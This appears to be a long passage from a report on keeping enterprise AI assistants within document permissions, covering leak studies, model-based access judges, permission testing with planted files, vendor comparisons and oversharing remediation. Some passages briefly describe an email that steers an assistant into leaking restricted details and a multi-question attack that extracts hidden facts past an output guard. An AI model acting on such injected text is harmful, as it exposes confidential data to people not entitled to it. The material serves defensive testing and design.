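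The survey's appendix explains that the figure counts forbidden passages the search retrieved. A system that ranks everything and filters afterwards is bound to retrieve such passages, so a high count at this stage is weak evidence of what workers saw. The appendix also gives two lower rates for leaks in the answers, 41.3% and 29.5%, based on keyword matching. These are more worrying because a working late filter should have prevented the leaks. Liu and colleagues do not explain whether the filter missed some passages or whether the answers came from a system without one. Applying authorisation first reduced all these rates to zero.

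Second-hand figures like these need checking. The same appendix reports 80% leakage for Arceo and Narsing's unfiltered search, but in their own paper that figure covers only the 90 manipulative probes. The ordinary probes leaked at 98% to 100%.

Enforcing permissions during retrieval still matters because text that leaves the database can end up in a log, a cache or another model's input, even if a filter removes it before the prompt. Namboothiri proposes authorization-first retrieval, in which permissions determine which passages can be candidates at all. This rules out such leaks, whereas a late filter has to run correctly at every point where text could leak.

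Two other studies in the survey report much lower leakage before their fixes. Budigi and Sirigiri moved the permission check into the database engine, and leakage between tenants fell from two leaks in 1,000 queries (0.2%) to none. If the true rate had stayed at 0.2%, 1,000 queries would still produce no leaks about 14% of the time. Nutakki reduced the exposure of forbidden text from 3.84% to zero. The table shows how much these rates depend on what each study counted.

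| Study | What it counted | Before | With permission filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arceo and Narsing | Requests for another tenant's files that returned any | 98–100% | 0% |
| *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* | Contexts that contained a forbidden item | 82% | 0% |
| Namboothiri, in the survey | Queries that retrieved forbidden passages | 86.1% | 0% |
| Nutakki, in the survey | Exposure of forbidden text | 3.84% | 0% |
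| Budigi and Sirigiri, in the survey | Leaks between tenants | 0.2% | 0% |

The leak rates of zero agree, but nearly all the studies in the survey tested the researchers' own defence, and 92% reported an improvement. These results show that filtering works when the records are right. However, a company can't use them to estimate its own leak rate without a filter, because that depends on how often its workers' questions involve restricted files.

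### Asking a model to judge access

Fixed filters need a label on every document, and somebody has to keep the labels current. Using a language model to decide access is appealing because the model can work from an ordinary description of each role and can judge a single paragraph in a document that mixes restricted and unrestricted material.

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a system in which one model judges whether the question suits the user's role, writes the answer, and then judges whether the answer suits the role. A separate model checks the answer against the sources. Since companies do not publish their permissions, the test used the game Dungeons & Dragons, in which each type of character can use only certain spells. The collection held 603 spell descriptions, and 261 of the 389 questions asked for something outside the user's role.

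The researchers scored the filter by F1, which combines two rates:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of blocked questions that should have been blocked, and recall is the share of forbidden questions that the filter blocked. The best model scored 0.89. A static filter that matched the user's role against the labels on each spell scored 0.93 to 0.94.

The errors behind this seemingly small gap can be calculated from the published precision and recall. The last row adds a filter that refuses every question.

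| Filter | F1 | Forbidden questions let through, of 261 | Permitted questions blocked, of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARBITER with its best model | 0.89 | About 23 (9%) | About 35 (28%) |
| Static filter with the same model | 0.93 | About 5 (2%) | About 32 (25%) |
| Refuses everything | 0.80 | 0 | 128 (100%) |

The AI filter let through more than four times as many forbidden questions as the static one, and it blocked slightly more of the permitted ones. Refusing every question would earn a score of 0.80, which also makes a score of 0.89 less impressive.

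The test probably makes ARBITER look better against the static filter than it would in a company. Some of the static filter's mistakes happened because the model already knew the game and answered from memory, which it could not do with a company's unpublished draft. The others happened because the search missed a relevant document. The AI filter could also use its knowledge of the game to judge who may see what, but a model would not already know a particular company's rules. Lorenzo and colleagues themselves think such a filter needs more work before it is ready for use.

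A model's judgements also depend on how people phrase their questions. Liu and colleagues cite a filter by Byun and colleagues that is meant to stop confidential questions from reaching an outside model. It caught 99% of them, but only 74% when the questions did not name the project.

Agents can also check permissions too late. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests agents on business tasks, and in it agents sometimes opened a record before establishing that they were allowed to. A general checklist removed nearly all of these early reads, and every model then succeeded on 97.2% to 100% of the tasks that involved restricted access. The models could evidently apply the rule, but without the checklist they sometimes applied it too late. Even a 97.2% success rate would mean an error in about one such task in 36, which is too many if the agent's own check is the only safeguard on salary records.

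The risk grows when one agent passes work to another. *EAIR* (2026) pairs an employee's assistant, which can read only a public directory, with a specialist agent that can read full personnel, finance or security records. A user with few permissions makes a harmless planning request without asking for private data. The specialist needs the user's identity to apply the user's permissions, so the study varies whether the identity and permissions are sent with the request. It also describes a fixed gate that refuses any request sent without a trusted record of the user's identity. The gate is safe, but it also refuses legitimate requests unless the first agent passes that identity on.

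For these reasons, several writers propose removing permission decisions from the model entirely. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) places a gate between the assistant and the document store that applies a written policy without reading the text of the request, so the wording cannot affect the decision. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) also proposes fixed rules outside the model, but uses AI to help draft and review them, with people responsible for their content. That division makes sense because people can inspect a proposed rule before it takes effect, whereas nobody checks thousands of individual decisions a day.

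Checking the finished answer is weaker still. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source. It stopped long word-for-word copying. But someone who asked three questions, adapting them to the replies, recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model, compared with 60.0% without the guard. After one question the figure was 3.3%, so a one-question test would have made the guard look almost perfect.

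### When someone else will read the answer

A filter that checks only the asker's permissions can still leak information, because other people often read what an assistant writes. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Position*, a Microsoft paper, in which Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to an email from her coworker Bob. The assistant searches everything Alice may open, so the draft may include details from files that are closed to Bob, and Alice may send it without noticing. Bob could also cause this on purpose, since his email becomes part of the prompt and can influence what the assistant looks up and writes. Bhatt and colleagues report that such attacks can succeed even when a person reviews both the email and the draft.

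Their remedy is to require permission for everyone in the exchange. In the notation of the earlier rule, a system may use document d only if

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(v, d) = permit for every participant v.

If a personnel officer asks for help answering an engineer's email about working abroad, the search excludes the confidential draft, even though the officer is allowed to read it. The reply gives the current limit of 30 days.

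The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* describes the same gap in shared workspaces. OAuth, the standard way for users to give an application access to their data, worked because the application returned the data to the user who granted access. An agent in a team channel replies to everyone there, and the systems the alliance describes check permissions when the agent retrieves a document but not when it posts the answer. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) extends the principle to groups of agents. An agent may legitimately hold a confidential value, but a violation happens when that value reaches a recipient who has no right to it.

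The stricter rule can exclude many useful files. Suppose a project has 200 relevant files, of which Alice can open 120 and Bob can open 100. They may have as few as 20 in common, or as many as 100. Each additional reader can reduce this number but never increase it, and in a channel with dozens of members, the only files left may be those that everybody in the company can open.

A bigger objection is that permission to open a file differs from permission to know something in it. Alice may be allowed to quote a customer a price even though the customer can't open the price list. Under the strict rule, the assistant can't help her write that email. A workable compromise would let her add a particular file by name. Deciding whether the customer may learn what is in the price list is much easier for her than spotting a stray detail in a finished draft.

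### Models trained on company files

Search filters can't stop a model from revealing documents it was trained on. Some companies fine-tune a model, which means they continue its training on their own documents so that it picks up their terms and formats. The model may later reveal the contents of those documents to any user, either verbatim or paraphrased. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the usual defences, such as removing names from the training data or adding random noise during training, reduce leaks but don't rule them out. A data loss prevention policy doesn't solve the problem either, because it can't detect whether a sentence came from a document that the user isn't allowed to open.

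Under their rule, a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person may open every document in its training data. If a model is trained on files that Alice and Charlie can open but Bob can't, Alice and Charlie may use it and Bob may not.

This forces a company to choose between serving more people and training on more documents. Bhatt and colleagues represent permissions as a network that links each document to each person or group that may open it. A safe model needs a set of people and a set of documents in which every person is linked to every document. Finding the largest such pair is impractical in a big company, so they use a shortcut. For each distinct access list, software collects the documents that everyone on the list may open, then adds anybody else who may open them all. It keeps the combination with the most links. Microsoft offers a version of this method in Copilot Tuning,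 a product for fine-tuning models on a company's own data.

Counting links can favour the wrong model. For example, in a company of 1,000 people, everyone might be allowed to open 2,000 documents, and the 300 engineers another 3,000. A model for the whole company would have 1,000 × 2,000 = 2,000,000 links, and one for the engineers would have 300 × 5,000 = 1,500,000. Counting links would select the company-wide model, which is not trained on any engineering files and may cover little beyond the staff handbook. An administrator who already knows which team needs the model can avoid this by naming the team, and the software then collects the documents that everyone on the team may open.

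The rule also makes permissions harder to change later. If an engineer loses access to one of the 5,000 documents, the company has to stop that engineer from using the model or retrain it without the document. With a search filter, the change takes effect as soon as the access list is updated.

### What a correct filter cannot prevent

All these methods depend on accurate permission records. Arceo and Narsing's guarantee assumes that the sign-in system identifies the user correctly and that every document carries the right owner. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of faulty labels. With complete labels, the filter kept out every forbidden document. When 12.5% of the labels were missing and the system treated unlabelled documents as open, 12.5% of the forbidden documents got through.

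Treating unlabelled documents as closed stopped this completely. Scores on ordinary questions fell slightly, from 0.250–0.369 across the models to 0.226–0.349, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For most companies, that loss would be worth accepting. Closing unlabelled documents does not help with wrong labels, which also let through 12.5% of the forbidden documents. A filter cannot correct oversharing either, because the record itself permits access.

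A worker can also lose access to a file during a long conversation. If the assistant has already quoted the file, the text stays in the conversation history, and the model can still use it. Arceo and Narsing's design therefore applies the access policy again at every turn.

Permissions cover documents, but a worker can learn something confidential without opening a confidential document. Suppose an engineer has access to a calendar that lists a meeting on "cutting remote days", a published guide in which the company's tax adviser recommends a limit of 15 days, and a payroll plan that schedules a change for July. An assistant that finds all three can tell the engineer that the limit will probably fall to 15 days in July. The engineer is allowed to read each source, and no access list covers the conclusion. A determined colleague could have worked it out without the assistant, but few people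 would have searched three systems to do so.

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that checking identity before retrieval is no longer enough, since ordinary permission rules can hardly constrain what a model does with text it has received. It describes finer filters that check individual names and other details before the text reaches the model. These would help if one passage revealed the secret, but here no single detail is confidential. In Nutakki's results, exposure of forbidden text fell to zero, but 0.04% of answers still contained sensitive information, down from 2.91%. The survey does not give the cause, which could be inference, the model's own knowledge or measurement error.

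To keep a conclusion confidential, a company has to restrict access to at least one of the documents that lead to it. In this example, hiding the payroll plan would keep the date from the engineer, but also from the managers who need it to plan the summer.

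## Testing permissions in a running system

A company that buys an assistant usually can't inspect its permission filter, and even a sound filter can fail if a connector holds an old access list or a software update breaks a rule. But the company can test permissions by signing in as different workers, asking about files whose contents it knows, and recording what the assistant shows each worker.

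### Test accounts and planted files

The tester sets up one account for each kind of worker whose access differs, such as a personnel officer, an engineer and a contractor. Long-serving employees' accounts are a poor substitute because years of project groups and shared links have given them access that nobody remembers.

One test account should have administrator rights. Anthropic promises in its guide to Claude's Microsoft 365 connector that users can't open other people's private files. ad-cloud-sec's *Privileged Accounts and the Claude M365 Connector* argues that this does not hold for administrators, because an app acting for them can also use their wider rights.

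The tester then plants files, each with a fact that appears nowhere else and a model could not guess. A grant of 4,137 euros works better than a 15-day limit, which an assistant might infer from other documents. If the figure appears in an answer to the engineer, the assistant has used the personnel file. Because every file has its own fact, the tester knows which one leaked. The facts should be invented, since a real secret would end up in the test's logs.

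In this example, all the files concern a made-up project called Heron. The last three columns give the correct result for each account.

| Planted file | Unique fact | Personnel officer | Engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the personnel folder | The moving grant is 4,137 euros | Fact | Nothing | Nothing |
| In the engineering folder | The prototype is in room K-619 | Nothing | Fact | Nothing |
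| In the engineering folder, shared with the contractor by name | The supplier code is QV-8264 | Nothing | Fact | Fact |
| Open to both employees, but labelled confidential and blocked from the assistant | The launch password is "marigold" | File name at most | File name at most | Nothing |
| On the intranet | The helpline is extension 7093 | Fact | Fact | Fact |

The cells marked "Fact" are as important as the others. If no account can get the moving grant out of the assistant, the software may never have indexed the file, and the engineer's empty result doesn't show that permissions work. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025), from a publisher of guides for administrators, shows how to rule this out. Copilot first found all three test documents. After the tester gave two of them a label that a DLP policy covered,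 the same search found only one. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, also recommends getting a baseline answer, enforcing the policy, and then repeating the prompt.

The tester asks the same questions from each account, word for word, and starts a new conversation for every question. Some questions should be ordinary ("Is there help with moving costs on Heron?"), some should name a file, and some should be broad ("Summarise everything we have on Heron"). None should contain the planted fact, because the assistant might repeat it from the question.

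### Checking citations, file names and previews

A program can search the saved replies for the planted facts, but a person should also look at everything else on the screen, because a file title such as "Plan to cut days abroad to 15" reveals the plan by itself. The tester can also put a unique word in each title so that the program catches leaked titles.

Some products show the names of files whose contents they withhold. Microsoft says that when a DLP policy blocks a labelled file, Copilot does not use its content but may still list the file in its citations. OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* likewise warns that a search can identify a file that ChatGPT can't read. Showing the name is harmless if the worker is allowed to open the file, but otherwise it is a leak.

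A refusal can reveal that restricted content exists. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a test in which the sender of a confidential email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" asked Copilot Chat about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. That reply is fine for the person who wrote the email, but a colleague could learn from the same reply that the project exists. To check for this, the tester can use an account without access to ask about a forbidden file and about a project that has no files. Both questions should get the same kind of reply.

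The tester should also share a conversation between accounts. According to Anthropic, people who join a shared Claude chat can't see the raw results from the connector, but they can see the replies Claude based on them. If the personnel officer shares a chat that gives the amount of the moving grant, the engineer can read it without access to the file.

### Repeating the test after a change

The tester should repeat the questions after someone loses access to a folder, after a file gets a new label, and after a person moves to another team. An engineer who moves to sales should lose access to the engineering files and gain access to the sales files. If the sales files don't appear, nothing has leaked, but the engineer will get incomplete answers.

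To measure the delay, the tester notes when the change was made and asks the same question every 15 minutes until the planted fact disappears. Each attempt needs a new conversation, because an old one may still contain text from the file. The tester should then check whether the assistant still repeats the fact in the old conversation. In Claude, connector results already in a stored chat remain there.

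With a federated connector, the answer to the next question should reflect a permission change. Claude's Microsoft 365 connector is federated, and ChatGPT's connectors to company files now are too. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), the company retired its administrator-managed synced connectors in October 2026 and replaced them with live access.

With a synced connector, the delay depends on how often it syncs. Under OpenAI's old system, changes to SharePoint files reached ChatGPT within an hour, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *ChatGPT Enterprise Connects to SharePoint Online* (2025). That system also matched people by email, which could go wrong when someone's Microsoft sign-in name differed from their email address. A test of any synced connector should therefore include an account with such a mismatch.

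Synced connectors are still common. Atlassian's *How Teamwork Graph connector permissions are kept in sync* describes one for its assistant, Rovo, that carries over permissions from systems such as Google Drive. Microsoft's Copilot connectors also copy content from outside systems into Microsoft's index. According to Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025), these connectors used to update permissions only during a full pass through the source, which ran once a day by default for most connectors. More frequent permission updates became generally available in July 2026.

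Two months earlier, Microsoft's white paper on rival products had listed immediate permission updates among Copilot's advantages. That may be true of files in SharePoint, but documents that Copilot reached through these connectors could have the same problem the white paper found in the rival products.

After a company withdraws access, the search tool's copy of the permission stays outdated for an average of half the time between syncs. A company that withdraws access 40 times a day and syncs once a day has about 40 × 0.5 = 20 outdated permissions at any moment. With hourly syncs, it has fewer than one on average.

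Changes to labels and policies also take time to work. According to Microsoft's documentation, a changed DLP policy can take up to four hours to take effect in Copilot. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that policy updates would sync within 30 minutes instead of up to two hours. But Redmond (2026) tested two kinds of new policy in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, and they took days to work even though the administration page showed that synchronisation was complete. Testers should therefore trust their own probes over the status page.

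A company that allows access only from approved computers should also repeat the questions on an unapproved one. Anthropic's tests found that Microsoft checks the connector's requests against the device the person used when they last connected, which may not be the device they are using now.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the accounts ask for forbidden facts 300 times and none appears. If each probe has the same independent probability p of causing a leak, the probability of a clean test is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that gives a clean test 5% of the time:

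(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If staff ask 2,000 questions a month that touch on files closed to them, a 1% leak rate would mean 20 leaks a month. To bring the upper limit on the leak rate down to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 probes without a leak. A fault that affects one probe in 1,000 would go undetected in a test of 300 probes about 74% of the time.

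The calculation also assumes that the probes are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the 300 probes are 15 questions about each of 20 files. If the usual fault is a wrong access list, either all 15 questions about a file will expose it or none will. The test then has only about 20 independent results, and the limit rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. One question about each of 300 files, spread over many folders and systems, provides far more evidence than 300 questions about a few files.

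The limit applies only to the accounts, locations and questions in the test. If the tester planted no files in mailboxes, a clean result is no evidence about email. But a single confirmed leak shows that something is broken, and the tester should trace it regardless of the average rate.

### Microsoft's test of four assistants

In its May 2026 comparison of Copilot with three rivals, Microsoft varied the conditions on a SharePoint file and gave each assistant the same prompt, which named the file, linked to it and asked for a summary. ChatGPT Enterprise used GPT-5.5 Thinking and Claude Enterprise used Opus 4.7, while Copilot and Gemini Enterprise chose their models automatically.

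| Condition of the file | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has no access | Not read | Not read | Not read | Not read |
| User has access, no label, no sensitive data | Read | Read | Read | Read |
| Sensitive data, no label | Read | Read | Read | Read |
| Sensitive data and a label, with a DLP policy that blocks Copilot | Blocked | Read | Read | Read |
| Encrypted by its label, user has access | Read | Not read | Not read | Not read |
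| Encrypted by its label, with a DLP policy that blocks Copilot | Blocked | Not read | Not read | Preview read |
| Encrypted, extraction forbidden, open in Excel | Blocked | Read | Not applicable | Read |
| Site hidden from search, user had not used the file recently | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Site hidden from search, user had used the file recently | Found | Found | Found | Found |
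| Site limited to certain groups, user not in them | Not read | Not read | Not read | Summary from search metadata |

Access permissions held in all four products, with one partial exception. When the file was on a site limited to certain groups, Claude told a user outside those groups that it had found the file and gave a high-level summary based on search metadata. A tester who checked only whether the user could open the file would have missed this.

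According to Microsoft's documentation, a DLP policy set to cover Copilot can't cover any other location, so it almost certainly didn't apply to the three rivals. Encryption worked better against them, but it also stopped them from helping people entitled to read the file.

Microsoft does not report how many times it tried each prompt in this test, so the results without leaks can't be used to estimate a leak rate. Prompts with a link test whether an assistant will open a particular file, but not whether a forbidden passage will appear in the answer to an ordinary question. It is also hard to explain why Claude did not decrypt the encrypted file in one condition but decrypted a preview in another, when the only stated difference was a policy for Copilot.

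Because Microsoft sells the product that came out best, its findings are worth comparing with the other vendors' documents. Anthropic says its connector inherently respects Microsoft's DLP policies, but Microsoft saw no DLP blocking in Claude. Both may be right about different kinds of policy. A rule that stops a person from opening a file should also stop an app acting for that person, but a rule that stops only Copilot from processing the file doesn't change the person's access, so the connector can still fetch it.

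Independent evidence is thin. *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a search for material about the publisher's own e-book. The publisher had used Microsoft's "restricted content discovery" setting to hide the site that stores the book's chapters, and Claude found related files but none from that site. This agrees with Microsoft's finding that the setting can work on outside assistants, but it was a single search. Microsoft also says the setting does not hide files that the user has worked with recently.

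Some of the products have changed since May. Administrators can now exclude SharePoint files with chosen sensitivity labels from ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*). Atlassian has added a similar control to Rovo (Donthini, 2026, *Rovo Enhances SharePoint & OneDrive Connector with Sensitivity Label Blocking*). Administrators have to choose the labels in each product, so a company with three assistants has three settings to test.

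These controls all miss sensitive files that nobody has labelled, and Copilot read such a file as readily as its rivals did. Microsoft plans a control that would keep these files out of Cowork's answers, and Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date.

### The Copilot fault that an access test would miss

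In January 2026, Copilot Chat was summarising emails that had confidential labels and that companies' DLP policies were meant to keep it from processing. Customers reported the fault on 21 January. In an advisory dated 3 February (CW1226324), Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders do not appear to have been affected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

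Microsoft replied that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. It also conceded that the behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience", which is meant to exclude protected content. The full statement is in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*.

The first part of the reply is plausible, since the emails were in the users' own folders. But as TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* points out, the issue was whether the AI was authorised to process the emails, which is what the policies covered. Companies may want to keep confidential text out of AI summaries because people paste the summaries into other documents, where the label no longer protects the text. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails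 to Copilot* notes that sent messages presumably included entire threads, so the exposed text may also have contained other people's emails.

Copilot would have passed a test of access alone throughout. The engineer's account would have found nothing in the personnel officer's mailbox, and the personnel officer would have seen only emails they could already open. To catch the fault, a tester has to ask about an item that the account may open but the assistant may not use, like the "marigold" file in the earlier table. The reply should not contain the fact stored in that item, even when the person asking wrote it.

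Such items also have to be in every place the assistant searches. A test that put a labelled email only in the inbox would have missed the fault, which affected the same email in Sent Items. The Project Bunny tester, whose organisation was affected, learned of the fault only from a reader's comment and remarked that checking Sent Items looks like an easy test for Microsoft to run. The fix had arrived by the time of the Project Bunny test.

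Some gaps are by design, so a tester should know about them before reporting a fault. According to Microsoft's documentation, its DLP block covers only emails sent since 1 January 2025, doesn't cover calendar invitations, and can't scan files that workers upload into a prompt. Bertram therefore recommends testing uploads and the different apps in which Copilot appears. One label setting, for example, stops Copilot from using a file in Word and Excel but leaves the file available to it in Teams and Copilot Chat.

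The range of files a policy covers also changes. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that from mid-April the block would extend to labelled Office files in all storage locations, including workers' own computers. Copilot might therefore be able to use a file in March but not in May, so the tester has to update the expected results.

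The fault lasted at least 13 days before Microsoft's advisory, and nobody outside Microsoft knows when it began. A company that kept a labelled email in Sent Items and asked Copilot about it every week would probably have found the fault within a week of its start. Once the accounts and files exist, the questions take minutes to run, so the tester can repeat them weekly and after every product update.

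These probes imitate ordinary workers, so a company should also have specialists test for security flaws that attackers can exploit. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) reported one such flaw in June, SearchLeak, which could expose a Copilot user's emails and files after one click on a link.

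## Deciding what the assistant may read

Permission tests can show that an assistant obeys the access lists, but not that the lists are right. Suppose someone in the personnel department saved a salary spreadsheet on a site in 2019 and opened the site to the whole company. Nobody outside the department knew the file was there. An engineer who now asks "What do people at my level earn?" may get the figures with a link to the spreadsheet, even though every permission check has worked. The company therefore has to decide what the assistant may read before staff start using it.

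### An old fault with a new effect

Oversharing usually builds up by accident. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a Microsoft presentation (Ke and Minasyan, 2026), lists four common causes in SharePoint: a site set to public, a default sharing link that works for everyone, a folder that no longer inherits its library's permissions, and a built-in group called "everyone except external users". Job changes also cause oversharing, because people who move to a new team often keep their old access "for a while" and nobody remembers to remove it.

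Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* argues that companies are wrong to treat oversharing as an AI problem, because Copilot only reflects permissions that were already bad. History supports this explanation. Delve, an earlier Microsoft app that suggested documents to users, caused similar alarm, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) blames careless permissions for both episodes. According to Security Magazine's *More than 1,000 Files Overexposed by Companies* (2019), the security vendor Varonis checked 785 companies and found that 22% of folders were open to every employee.

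However, a bad permission does no damage until someone uses it. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would come across the salary file each year by browsing, and one in 20 would ask the assistant a question that brings it up. In a company of 5,000, the number of people who see the file rises from 5 to 250 a year, although no permission has changed. The assistant also shows sensitive data to people who were not looking for it. In Petri's example, a finance analyst asks Copilot to summarise pay trends and gets a spreadsheet of bonuses. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* explains that Copilot does not raise anyone's access but makes existing access "far more visible and efficient".

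The permissions problem is old, but much of the harm is new because launching the assistant multiplies the exposure. The riskiest sites therefore need protection first. If the launch added no harm, a company could clean up permissions at its usual pace afterward. Petri also recommends protecting the riskiest sites first, so its advice fits the view that the launch adds harm better than its title does.

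### What the sellers' figures show

Most of the published rates come from firms that sell software to fix the problem. The table combines the 2019 figures with Varonis' *State of Data Security Report* (2025), Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025) and Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (2026).

| Seller | Organisations checked | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Varonis, 2019 | 785 | 53% had at least 1,000 sensitive files open to all employees |
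| Varonis, 2025 | 1,000 | 90% had sensitive files open to all employees through Copilot |
| Concentric AI, first half of 2025 | A selection of its customers | 57% of the records open to the whole organisation contained sensitive information |
| Cyera, 2026 | "Hundreds" | More than 23,000 sensitive files were open to every employee in a typical organisation |

Each seller decides what counts as sensitive, and none gives an error rate for the software that classifies the data. In the 90% figure, an organisation with one exposed file also counts the same as one with a million. Concentric AI left out values below 1,000 because it assumed those customers had already fixed the problem, which raises its averages. Its 57% is the share of widely shared records that are sensitive, not the share of sensitive records that are widely shared. Petri quotes another figure from the firm, that 16% of business-critical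 data is overshared, but it does not appear in this report.

Concentric AI also reports that Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per organisation during just over 3,000 user interactions. That is nearly 1,000 records per interaction, far more than an answer could use, so the count is a poor measure of what workers saw.

The figures still make it likely that a large company has a problem, because three competing firms with separate samples all found one. But a particular company can't use them to estimate how big its own problem is. To find out, a tester can sign in as an ordinary employee, draw 300 files at random from everything the account can open, and ask the files' owners which ones the employee should not see. If the owners identify 15, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 8%.

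### Choosing sources and hiding risky sites

A company should connect a source only if workers need answers from it. It can identify these sources from the questions it collected for its own test. Real questions tend to concentrate on a few documents, as the student survey in Warsaw found, so a small selection can cover many questions. Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, examined Copilot with the university NTNU in *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024) ("Copilot with privacy glasses on"). It advises organisations to also consider narrower tools, such as a chatbot that searches only selected, quality-checked internal sources.

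Choosing what the assistant may read is harder when nobody knows what the files contain. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly two-thirds of companies have lost track of their data*, reports a survey by the security company Thales in which only 34% of organisations knew where all their data was. A company that has lost track can still begin with the places it knows to be sensitive, such as those Petri lists: personnel, finance, legal, executive planning, mergers and customer escalations.

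Microsoft offers two ways to keep SharePoint sites out of Copilot while a company repairs its permissions. The first is an allow list. According to Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*, administrators approve up to 100 sites, and Copilot and company-wide search then leave out most of the rest. Approving a hub site also approves the sites attached to it, which don't count towards the 100, so administrators should check all of them. Workers can still find their own files, files colleagues shared with them directly, and files they have opened before, so an engineer who once opened the salary spreadsheet could still get it from Copilot.

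The second is a block list, called Restricted Content Discovery, which hides chosen sites from Copilot and company-wide search. Until recently it did not hide files the user had just worked on, but Microsoft (2026) announced that it would hide those too from late July. That closes a gap, but if a personnel officer edits a file on a hidden site in the morning, Copilot can no longer find it for her later.

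Hiding a site does not change its permissions, so anyone with access can still open the files directly. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, the files also stay in the index, where legal searches can still find them, although Petri describes the setting as excluding sites from Copilot's indexing. The setting does not work on OneDrive, where workers keep their own files, and it can take over a week to apply fully to a site with more than 500,000 items.

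The next table compares the costs of these two controls with those of three others.

| Control | What it does | Who loses answers |
|---|---|---|
| Allow list | Limits Copilot and company-wide search to approved sites, plus each worker's own and recent files | Everyone who needs the other sites, including staff without Copilot |
| Hiding a site | Keeps the site's files out of Copilot and company-wide search | Everyone entitled to open the site, including the people who use it daily |
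| Limiting a site to a group | Blocks everybody else, even if they hold a sharing link | People outside the group who had a good reason to open a file |
| DLP policy on a label | Stops Copilot from using files that carry the label | Everyone entitled to read those files |
| Archiving old files | Takes them out of ordinary use | People who need an old contract or a rule that still applies |

Microsoft warns that overuse of the hiding setting can lead to "inaccurate or incomplete results". Inaccurate results are worse than incomplete ones. If the company hides the site with its current policy on working abroad, but a copy of the old policy remains on a project site, the assistant will give the old policy's answer, "20 days". Before hiding a site, the tester should therefore ask the questions that the site normally answers and see what the assistant finds without it.

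### Repairing permissions, labels and old files

Hiding a site is only a temporary fix, so each hidden site needs a date by which its owner must repair access. Ke and Minasyan's order is to find the high-risk sites, protect them temporarily, repair access, and then set safer defaults for new sites. For the repair, Petri recommends starting with company-wide groups, anonymous links, sites without an owner and folders with broken inheritance. This makes sense because removing one company-wide group can restrict access to thousands of files.

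Repairs often stall because someone has to judge who needs access. CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) surveyed 279 IT decision-makers and found that 63% of organisations put off or limited access reviews because they took too long, and 46% struggled to get employees to complete them. CoreView sells software for this job, but the finding is plausible. Site owners are more likely to answer one question about a group ("Should all 5,000 employees see this site?") than 400 questions about files.

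Some people will lose access they rely on, as Microsoft acknowledges. The owner can check the site's access records to see who has opened files in recent months, and consult those people before restricting access.

Labels and DLP policies come later because they depend on work that few companies have done. Varonis found labelled files in only one company in ten. Cyera reports that 97% of sensitive data has no label, that 83% of the labels it found were wrong or too weak, and that about 40% of the file types companies use cannot be labelled. Both firms have a commercial interest in alarming figures, but even if the true figures were half as bad, a DLP policy that relied on labels would miss much of what it should block. Datatilsynet nevertheless regards labels as a condition of using Copilot where it can reach sensitive personal data, and wants them on each document at least. Ke and Minasyan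 suggest requiring a label whenever someone creates a site, which protects new material while the company labels the old. Labelling everything confidential is also a mistake, because the assistant can then answer very little.

The last step is dealing with old files. Concentric AI classed about 12% of its customers' records as stale, meaning more than seven years old, and about a quarter as duplicates. Microsoft has a tool that finds unused files and files without an owner, writes to the likely owners, and archives the files or makes them read-only if nobody replies. The assistant can still quote an old policy that has been made read-only.

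A document's age also doesn't reliably show whether it is out of date. Pension terms from 2009 may still bind the company, while a policy from 2025 may have lapsed in January 2026. A fixed expiry period suits project chats and meeting notes. A policy's owner should archive the old version on the day the new one takes effect.

### Rules for outside vendors' connectors

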